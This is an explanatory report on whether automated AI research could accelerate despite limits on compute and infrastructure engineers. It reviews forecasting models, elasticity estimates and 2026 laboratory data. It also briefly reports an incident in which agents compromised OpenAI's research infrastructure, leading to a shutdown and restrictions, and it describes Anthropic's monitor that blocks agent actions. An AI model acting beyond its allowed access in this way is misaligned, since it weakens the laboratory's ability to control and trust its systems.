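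The labour part of the model suits infrastructure engineering well. If people still have to do 1% of the work, f can't pass 99%, and no amount of AI coding makes up for that 1%. But the C^ζ term assumes that the laboratory can use all its chips however few people there are to set them up. In practice, a shortage of engineers would leave chips idle, but in a Cobb-Douglas formula more chips compensate for the shortage.

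METR (2026) also used Cobb-Douglas between kinds of work, in a July note on how much AI speeds up researchers. The exponent on the amount of code is the share of time researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time coding and AI lets them produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with anything else, their output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's no-substitution rule, which follows Amdahl's law, gives 1.8 times for the same researchers. The lower figure is more believable for a run that somebody has to launch.

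### The exchange between the modellers

Kwa had asked Lifland why AI Futures Project didn't use Cobb-Douglas, since its estimate of ρ was so close to zero. Kwa recalls Lifland answering that the formula would give infinite progress from infinite compute with the same staff, which Lifland considered implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, because he thought researchers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times. He also argued that the choice of formula hardly affects the results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he was forecasting.

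An AI Futures forecaster replied publicly that this isn't true of the AI Futures Model, where AI eventually automates all coding and labour can outgrow compute by much more. The forecaster accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, which never reaches full automation. The two models treat substitution differently mainly because AI takes over the last tasks only in the AI Futures Model.

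They also disagreed about whether to date the milestone from uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI. Kwa thought uplift would give a more precise date than time horizons. For example, if AI had automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, a logistic curve through those points would reach 95% before about 2045. The forecaster doubted that anyone knew current uplift well enough for this, and thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model implied. Both accepted that uplift might become the better measure by the end of 2026.

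### Uplift as the new measure

AI Futures Project's August 2026 update estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up coding). The forecasters give uplift the most weight. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold uplift. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and would put the automated coder in spring 2028.

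A reader objected that uplift, however large, does not show that a company could do without its programmers, because AI that multiplies their work may still produce nothing alone. Under the AI Futures Model's formula for coding labour, a 20-fold gain is possible when AI does 86% of coding tasks at unlimited speed and people do the other 14%. If that 14% included keeping large training runs going, a laboratory that dismissed its infrastructure engineers could no longer train large models.

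The full model fits the automation curve to current uplift and its growth rate, then uses it to estimate when AI alone can do the full range of tasks. It doesn't treat a 20-fold uplift as proof of an automated coder. The estimate depends on the curve continuing smoothly through 100%, and measurements of today's uplift come almost entirely from tasks that AI already does well.

The August update added a delay that the December model left out. AI Futures Project now simulates the training run of the leading AI model, because a better algorithm helps only after the laboratory has trained a model with it. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, suspects that the forecasting model still omits similar delays, since real AI research has many more interacting stages. In his own forecast, he therefore gives each simulation a 25% chance of a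 minimum takeoff length of six months. That minimum would cover time spent preparing a new cluster or tracing faults one by one, along with any other steps the forecasters haven't thought of.

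## Estimates of whether AI labour can replace experiments

The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model both let extra labour make up for scarce experiment compute, to a degree that the forecasters set by judgement. Whether labour can do this in practice depends largely on the size of the experiments a laboratory needs. If researchers can learn enough from many small runs, more code and better experiment design make up for much of the shortage. If only runs near the size of the largest models are informative, a laboratory can do only as many as its chips allow, however many AI researchers it has.

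The answer also determines how much infrastructure engineering matters. Suppose a small test takes five days to code and two hours to launch. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the human work per test would fall from 5.25 days to 0.25, and the same engineers could run 21 times as many tests. In the invented 100-day cycle for a large experiment, people work for 70 days, 45 of them on infrastructure. If AI did the other 25 days of work instantly, the same engineers could run only about 1.6 times as many large experiments.

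Small runs also fail less often. Llama 3's training job stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day on 16,000 GPUs. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, a job on eight GPUs would stop about once every 260 days. A laboratory that could do all its research on small runs would still need infrastructure engineers to train its final models, but infrastructure work would rarely delay the research.

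### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from data on leading AI companies. They looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. Their regression is:

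ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, extra labour can keep speeding up progress on the same chips. If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed it up.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although those ranges add up to 25.

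| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Headcount | PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from product and operations staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up for each year |
| Research compute | One third of training compute, for every company and year |
| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports |
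| Price of compute | Rental prices of the GPUs each company probably used, per unit of computation |

The one-third ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu call it their coarsest variable.

They ran the regression in two ways. One counts total research compute, whatever the size of the runs, and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. The other counts the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could afford:

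E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can accurately predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The estimate for this version is σ = −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

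The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their research spending rose, as expected when one input can replace the other. The share they spent on frontier experiments also rose despite the higher price, which is how buyers respond when they can't replace an input.

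In a forecast that gives labour and compute equal weight, 1,000 times the labour on the same chips would make progress about 330 times faster at σ = 2.58 and no faster at σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when progress on fixed hardware would explode, meaning accelerate without limit, once AI can fully replace human researchers. In their model, φ (phi) measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones, and λ (lambda) is the exponent on parallel research. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if φ alone exceeds 1. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

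### Weaknesses in the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods.

| Variation | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wage changes predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

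They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, though a high one, at roughly 300 times today's pace with equal weights. The elasticity is also close to the AI Futures Model's choice, which is equivalent to 0.87.

The frontier estimate assumes that research compute is always one third of training compute. This makes E the same in every year by construction, so the data can't show whether companies chose to run more or fewer frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. Part of the gap may come from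 companies counting many experiments as training.

One critic pointed out that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million for 2023 and 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that the error wouldn't affect σ if its size was unrelated to wages and compute prices, but accepted that it should make readers less certain.

The regression also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute. Another critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its GPUs only 1.18-fold, yet Anthropic spends more on GPUs. Whitfill accepted that the method leaves out the cost of hiring quickly and the discounts available to large buyers of chips. Hiring costs are probably high for infrastructure engineers, because few people have run the largest clusters.

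A further theoretical objection is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Because both inputs double, neither limits the other, and progress explodes whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill accepted this argument for total compute. For frontier experiments, it holds only if the laboratory stops making its largest models bigger, because otherwise each experiment grows along with efficiency.

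Whitfill and Wu at first preferred the frontier version and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. In their paper, they don't choose between the two versions. They later joined Cunningham in writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Why compute might limit progress only late

Before this estimate, the figures in the debate came from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study of US manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Forethought calculates that, at that value, AI research on the same chips could never go more than about six times faster than today.

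With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would be 0.5^(−5), or about 30 times today's pace. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Studies of other industries usually cover periods when the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could change it many thousandfold. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever has become abundant. Fast AI workers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

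The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Finally, AI can be improved in several ways, such as with better data or better software around an existing model, and only one of them has to avoid the compute limit.

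With ρ at −0.2, 1,000 times the labour makes progress 10 times faster, and 100,000 times the labour makes it 20 times faster, so the ceiling on the speed of progress has little effect until labour has grown enormously. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

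The value of ρ depends heavily on judgement. After talking to researchers, Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and it favours values of ρ that avoid such ceilings. The formula therefore adds no evidence for these judgements. They also assume that AI can do infrastructure work, since Forethought's examples of what abundant labour could do include optimising every part of the software and stopping experiments early. A laboratory where people still ran the cluster would hit its limit sooner.

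### Training time

More chips for experiments would not remove the delay while a new model trains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses this delay separately from the supply of chips, because each generation of AI can improve the next only after a training run that may last months.

Forethought suggests that laboratories could improve models without retraining them from scratch, by writing better prompts or surrounding software or by doing short additional training. They could also use better algorithms to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days. If each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time approaches zero. Forethought concludes that training time would probably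 delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are less sure in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such delays would limit progress.

Forethought's calculation reduces computing time but not preparation time. Suppose people take 40 days to prepare each 60-day run. Cutting the run to 20 days would shorten the cycle from 100 days to 60, and even an instantaneous run would leave 40 days of preparation. Better algorithms alone could therefore make the cycle at most 2.5 times faster. This limit applies only if each new model needs fresh preparation.

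### The slow corporations and frontier scale

A thought experiment approaches the question by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Similar to a leading company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
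| GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, and AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI workers who think 50 times faster than people. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. The argument is that they should then expect AutomatedCorp to achieve a great deal, because there is no evidence that extra labour stops helping at exactly today's level. The accompanying guesses are that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

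Critics replied that laboratories have adapted to their present mix of people and chips. A company that suddenly had 625,000 GPUs per researcher wouldn't know how to use them, whereas one that had always worked that way would have automated much more. SlowCorp would also struggle to keep 500 million chips busy with 800 people, so part of its handicap is a shortage of infrastructure engineers. AutomatedCorp has the opposite advantage only if its AI workers also do infrastructure engineering.

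The author argues that labour and compute needn't stay in a narrow balance, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and still helps. One commenter objected that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models did not grow over that period. If those experiments are the real input, this history is not evidence of what happens when labour grows and the number of those experiments doesn't.

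The author answered that "frontier scale" is not a fixed quantity, because progress towards AI that can automate research matters, at whatever size that takes. The author argued that if lessons from small runs did not transfer to larger ones, most past discoveries would be useless for future models, yet today's language models still use the transformer, a design developed with much smaller runs. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Another commenter guessed, without inside knowledge, that developers usually test a new algorithm with compute within a factor of 100 of the final run's.

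There is some evidence both for and against the idea that small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, predicting how a known method scales is easier than discovering whether a new one will. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas said in an interview that changes that help at small scale can hurt at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite measurements showing that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Progress may need large runs, or researchers may have concentrated on large models because companies kept buying more chips, and would find better small-scale methods if the chip supply stopped growing. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and consider it unclear whether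 experiments must grow with the largest training runs.

The author also suggested that an automated company could aim for a smaller frontier training run, of about 10^25 FLOP, and do many experiments near that size. It would give up perhaps a factor of a thousand in compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this was plausible. This approach would also reduce the need for infrastructure engineers, since none of the runs would set a size record.

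### Testing the question directly

Epoch AI has argued that the existing data are too weak to settle the dispute and that running experiments is the best way forward. It has also estimated the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Epoch's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if there were no other bottlenecks.

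Those estimates measure research effort by counting published papers, so they miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and they leave out compute. Epoch guesses that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with a fixed supply of chips, only the third spent on labour can contribute to the acceleration. This cuts the estimates to about 0.4 to 0.6, so progress slows down rather than speeding up.

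Epoch proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. It also proposes testing whether algorithms that work in small runs work in large ones. It concedes that tests at frontier scale would need a frontier laboratory's compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human teams to make such trials cheaper. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

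A trial with small budgets would be easiest to run but would involve almost no infrastructure engineering. It could therefore make labour look like a better replacement for compute than it is in a company that depends on large runs.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues think experiment compute could hold back self-improving AI if compute and AI labour are strong complements, but they don't estimate how large this effect is. Instead, they ask whether AI already speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

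They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, and a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the current effect is 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when measured gains were close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and add that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity because labour is only one input. If labour had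 a weight of one third, as in Epoch's calculation, a fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

The figure is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise. In a note on the work, METR researchers Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

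Other METR results suggest that adding AI labour can stop helping even when experiments are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, much sooner than human contributors' gains did. The runs were small, so a shortage of infrastructure engineers can't explain that result.

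### Infrastructure engineers counted as ordinary labour

All these studies treat infrastructure engineers as interchangeable with other staff. Whitfill and Wu's headcount covers whole companies, and where they lacked financial statements, they used the pay of research scientists. One of Epoch's estimates uses OpenAI's total staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to the problem. In its model, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as technology improves. But the model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show what happens when there are too few people to keep the chips busy.

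Treating all labour as one input probably overstates how well AI could replace compute if people still ran the infrastructure. Companies that doubled their staff in the past presumably hired infrastructure engineers along with researchers, so the data reflect growth in both. AI that only writes code would add only one of these kinds of labour.

Suppose a company needs one infrastructure engineer for every 500 GPUs in large runs, but can freely substitute between compute and the rest of its staff. If infrastructure engineers were a tenth of the staff, the company's labour as a whole would look easy to substitute for compute, but buying more GPUs without hiring more of these engineers would leave some of the GPUs idle.

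Cunningham and colleagues have asked laboratories to publish staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers. Even those figures would not separate people who write evaluation scripts from people who set up new clusters. Their survey of managers would be easier to adapt, by adding a question about how much more progress a team would make with twice as many infrastructure engineers and everything else unchanged.

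## What AI does in the laboratories' own engineering work in 2026

Most of the forecasts assume that AI will learn infrastructure engineering soon after coding, or treat the two as one skill. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on AI's part in their own engineering, which offer some evidence on the order in which AI learns these skills. The companies tend to report three activities together: writing and tuning training code, diagnosing failures, and deciding what to do to a live run, such as whether to stop it or continue with a known fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team did all three when it adapted its software to several clusters, traced a rare crash to a summation function, and launched with faults it hadn't fixed.

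### Writing and tuning training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides model building into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research means choosing experiments and interpreting them. Anthropic's figures for engineering therefore include infrastructure work but don't separate it from the other work its engineers do.

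Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These figures don't separate out the code that runs the clusters, so people could still be writing all of it if it makes up less than a fifth of the total.

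Anthropic also tests tuning by giving each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a real-world training speedup. The test is also far easier to repeat than the tuning of a large run.

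OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the text the company's coding agents produced into six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

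AI was already writing infrastructure code at the start of the year, but the category combines it with research code, and the amount of text is a poor measure of the labour saved. An agent that writes a status note every ten minutes during a three-week run produces a lot of text but may save an engineer very little time.

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI counts the people who build research infrastructure among its researchers. It also found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though it had much more compute than in 2025. The experiment count doesn't distinguish a test on a few chips from a run on thousands.

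Epoch AI studied the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. The repository contains a product, not OpenAI's training systems, so this is evidence only about ordinary software engineering.

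### Diagnosing failures

In the clearest infrastructure example, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

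This is real infrastructure engineering on live systems, but guesses about the fault were easy to test. Tens of thousands of jobs can't each have used thousands of chips, so most must have been small, and Claude could test a guess by starting another small job. The GPT-4.5 team had no such quick check for its rare crash. Anthropic also chose the incident as an example of success. It reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but those tasks include many kinds of work besides infrastructure, and another copy of Claude judged the results.

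OpenAI's evidence is less dramatic but perhaps more convincing, because it concerns what its staff stopped doing. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for the decline. Staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure, though OpenAI calls these reports anecdotal.

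The team that ended its sessions moved to work that AI hadn't taken over, as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model assumes. But the requests that disappeared were presumably the common ones, such as those from researchers who couldn't get a job to start. The infrastructure teams themselves would deal with a different kind of problem, such as a new cluster whose network fails under full load.

OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released earlier in the year, helped with its own training and deployment. This is a direct claim about infrastructure work, but it doesn't include a measure of how much of the work the model did. Some of that work was also deployment, which means serving a finished model to users and doesn't speed up experiments.

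Agents still need help with longer tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's data for the six months to July. The figure excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear and tasks that failed, including those that failed despite human help.

When an agent needs an engineer's help with infrastructure, the timing of that help matters more than its length. If an agent could repair a crashed run overnight but needs an engineer to answer one question, the chips may still sit idle until morning.

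### Deciding what to do to a live run

OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic says that people supply the goals and Claude finds the method, and that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still has large gaps, in engineering as well as research. Neither company describes an AI system that decided by itself to stop a large run, return it to an earlier checkpoint or change its settings.

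The closest thing to a test of such decisions used 129 moments from real work sessions at Anthropic, some of them spent finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each, a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed its models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

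The researchers had chosen badly in all of these moments, so their choices were easy to improve on. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. An AI system in charge of a run would face both kinds of moment without knowing which it was in, and its mistakes would have worse consequences.

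Anthropic's second set of figures, published in September 2026, measures how closely people supervise AI's work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

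Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured was at level 5. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude examined how people carried out each task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

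The 26% covers all kinds of work, so infrastructure could make up much of it or none. The other two numbers are slightly more informative. If infrastructure is more than a tenth of the measured work, Claude must be at least collaborating on some of it. People still supervise whatever infrastructure work the index covers, since nothing has reached level 5.

Anthropic's agents nevertheless act on live systems in large numbers. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks their actions before they run, and that month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

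An incident at OpenAI shows why a laboratory might keep people in charge of work even when AI can do it. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training code and restored it with many more restrictions. Its computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Part of that drop came from a deliberate two-week pause, so it doesn't show how long the adaptation took.

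On August 7 OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs. The restrictions therefore left few chips idle, as in the 100-day example of the two-team laboratory, where other jobs are always waiting. The replacement work may not have been as valuable, however.

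### From more code to faster research

In METR's July 2026 note, Kwa asks what eight times as much code per engineer implies for research. The opinion is his own, and others at METR disagree. His simplest formula is the Cobb-Douglas one that gave a 2.8-fold gain per researcher. He also allows for researchers who change how they spend their time, with two equations:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

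U is the rise in a researcher's output, called researcher uplift, and M is the rise in code, here 8. β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how much faster an hour of coding goes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. With β at 0.5, he calculates:

| σ | Speedup of an hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
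| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The uplift hardly changes, because researchers held up by other work would shift time to it from coding. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must be coding much faster. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, code output could at most double. Kwa thinks it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, so he puts σ at 0.5 or more.

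This is some evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's own day. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure when a different team does that work. A researcher waiting for that team to prepare a cluster might write more code in the meantime, and the formula would count the extra code as useful. Kwa acknowledges that people may write code because it has become fun.

He also tries a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, so that its speedup is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If low-stakes code used to take half of coding time, it is now 23 times faster to write, high-stakes code is 2.8 times faster to write, and uplift is 2.5. Code that can stop a whole cluster probably counts as high-stakes. But the 2.8 follows from his assumption, and nobody has measured it.

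The estimate would be lower if AI makes code longer without making it do more. In a METR trial in 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa thinks a reasonable central estimate is about 2.5, and that AI's help with other tasks could make it higher.

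Research as a whole speeds up by less than the gain in labour, because it also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt that raises the labour gain to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times faster.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and said that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It put little weight on informal polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster.

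If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times faster, close to Kwa's estimate. By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up can have taken at most 56% of the time before AI sped up the rest. Infrastructure engineering could easily fit within that limit, so even a doubling doesn't show that AI has automated it.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion and its view of the obstacles changed several times. Its team also disagreed internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating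 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most human contributors were still using AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### From code written to software released

Outside the laboratories, economists have traced the gains from AI coding through to finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might be using AI privately. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, the researchers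 ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The combined effect of adopting all three shrinks at each stage of production:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
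| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it is 0.25, or ρ = −3 in the CES formula. With a single stage and equal weights, unlimited code would then raise output by at most 26%.

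That is well below Kwa's minimum of 0.5 for Anthropic, partly because Kwa infers research output from the amount of code, while the economists measure releases. His simplest formula would predict 4.2 times the output from 17.3 times as many lines, whereas releases rose 1.3-fold. Releases don't capture everything of value to a developer, but the gap is a good reason to distrust estimates based on lines of code.

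The result is only an analogy for AI laboratories. The study doesn't cover internal-only software, such as a laboratory's training systems. Developers on GitHub may also have had nothing more worth releasing, and the new apps in four large app stores didn't raise total use, whereas a laboratory can use any improvement that makes its models better. Laboratories also wait for chips, which have no counterpart in the study.

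The closest parallel is code review. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code, which is the pattern Demirer and colleagues describe. It has since added an automated Claude reviewer. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, leaving people to deal with the rest.

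### Early or late

The evidence for AI doing infrastructure work gets weaker from writing code to running live experiments.

| Work | Documented AI work | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and tuning training code | Most of Anthropic's merged code; much of what OpenAI's agents write | Set goals and review changes |
| Diagnosing failures | The crash at Anthropic; fewer requests for help at OpenAI | Start investigations and step in on longer tasks |
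| Deciding what to do to a live run | None for large runs | Decide whether to scale, pause or deploy |

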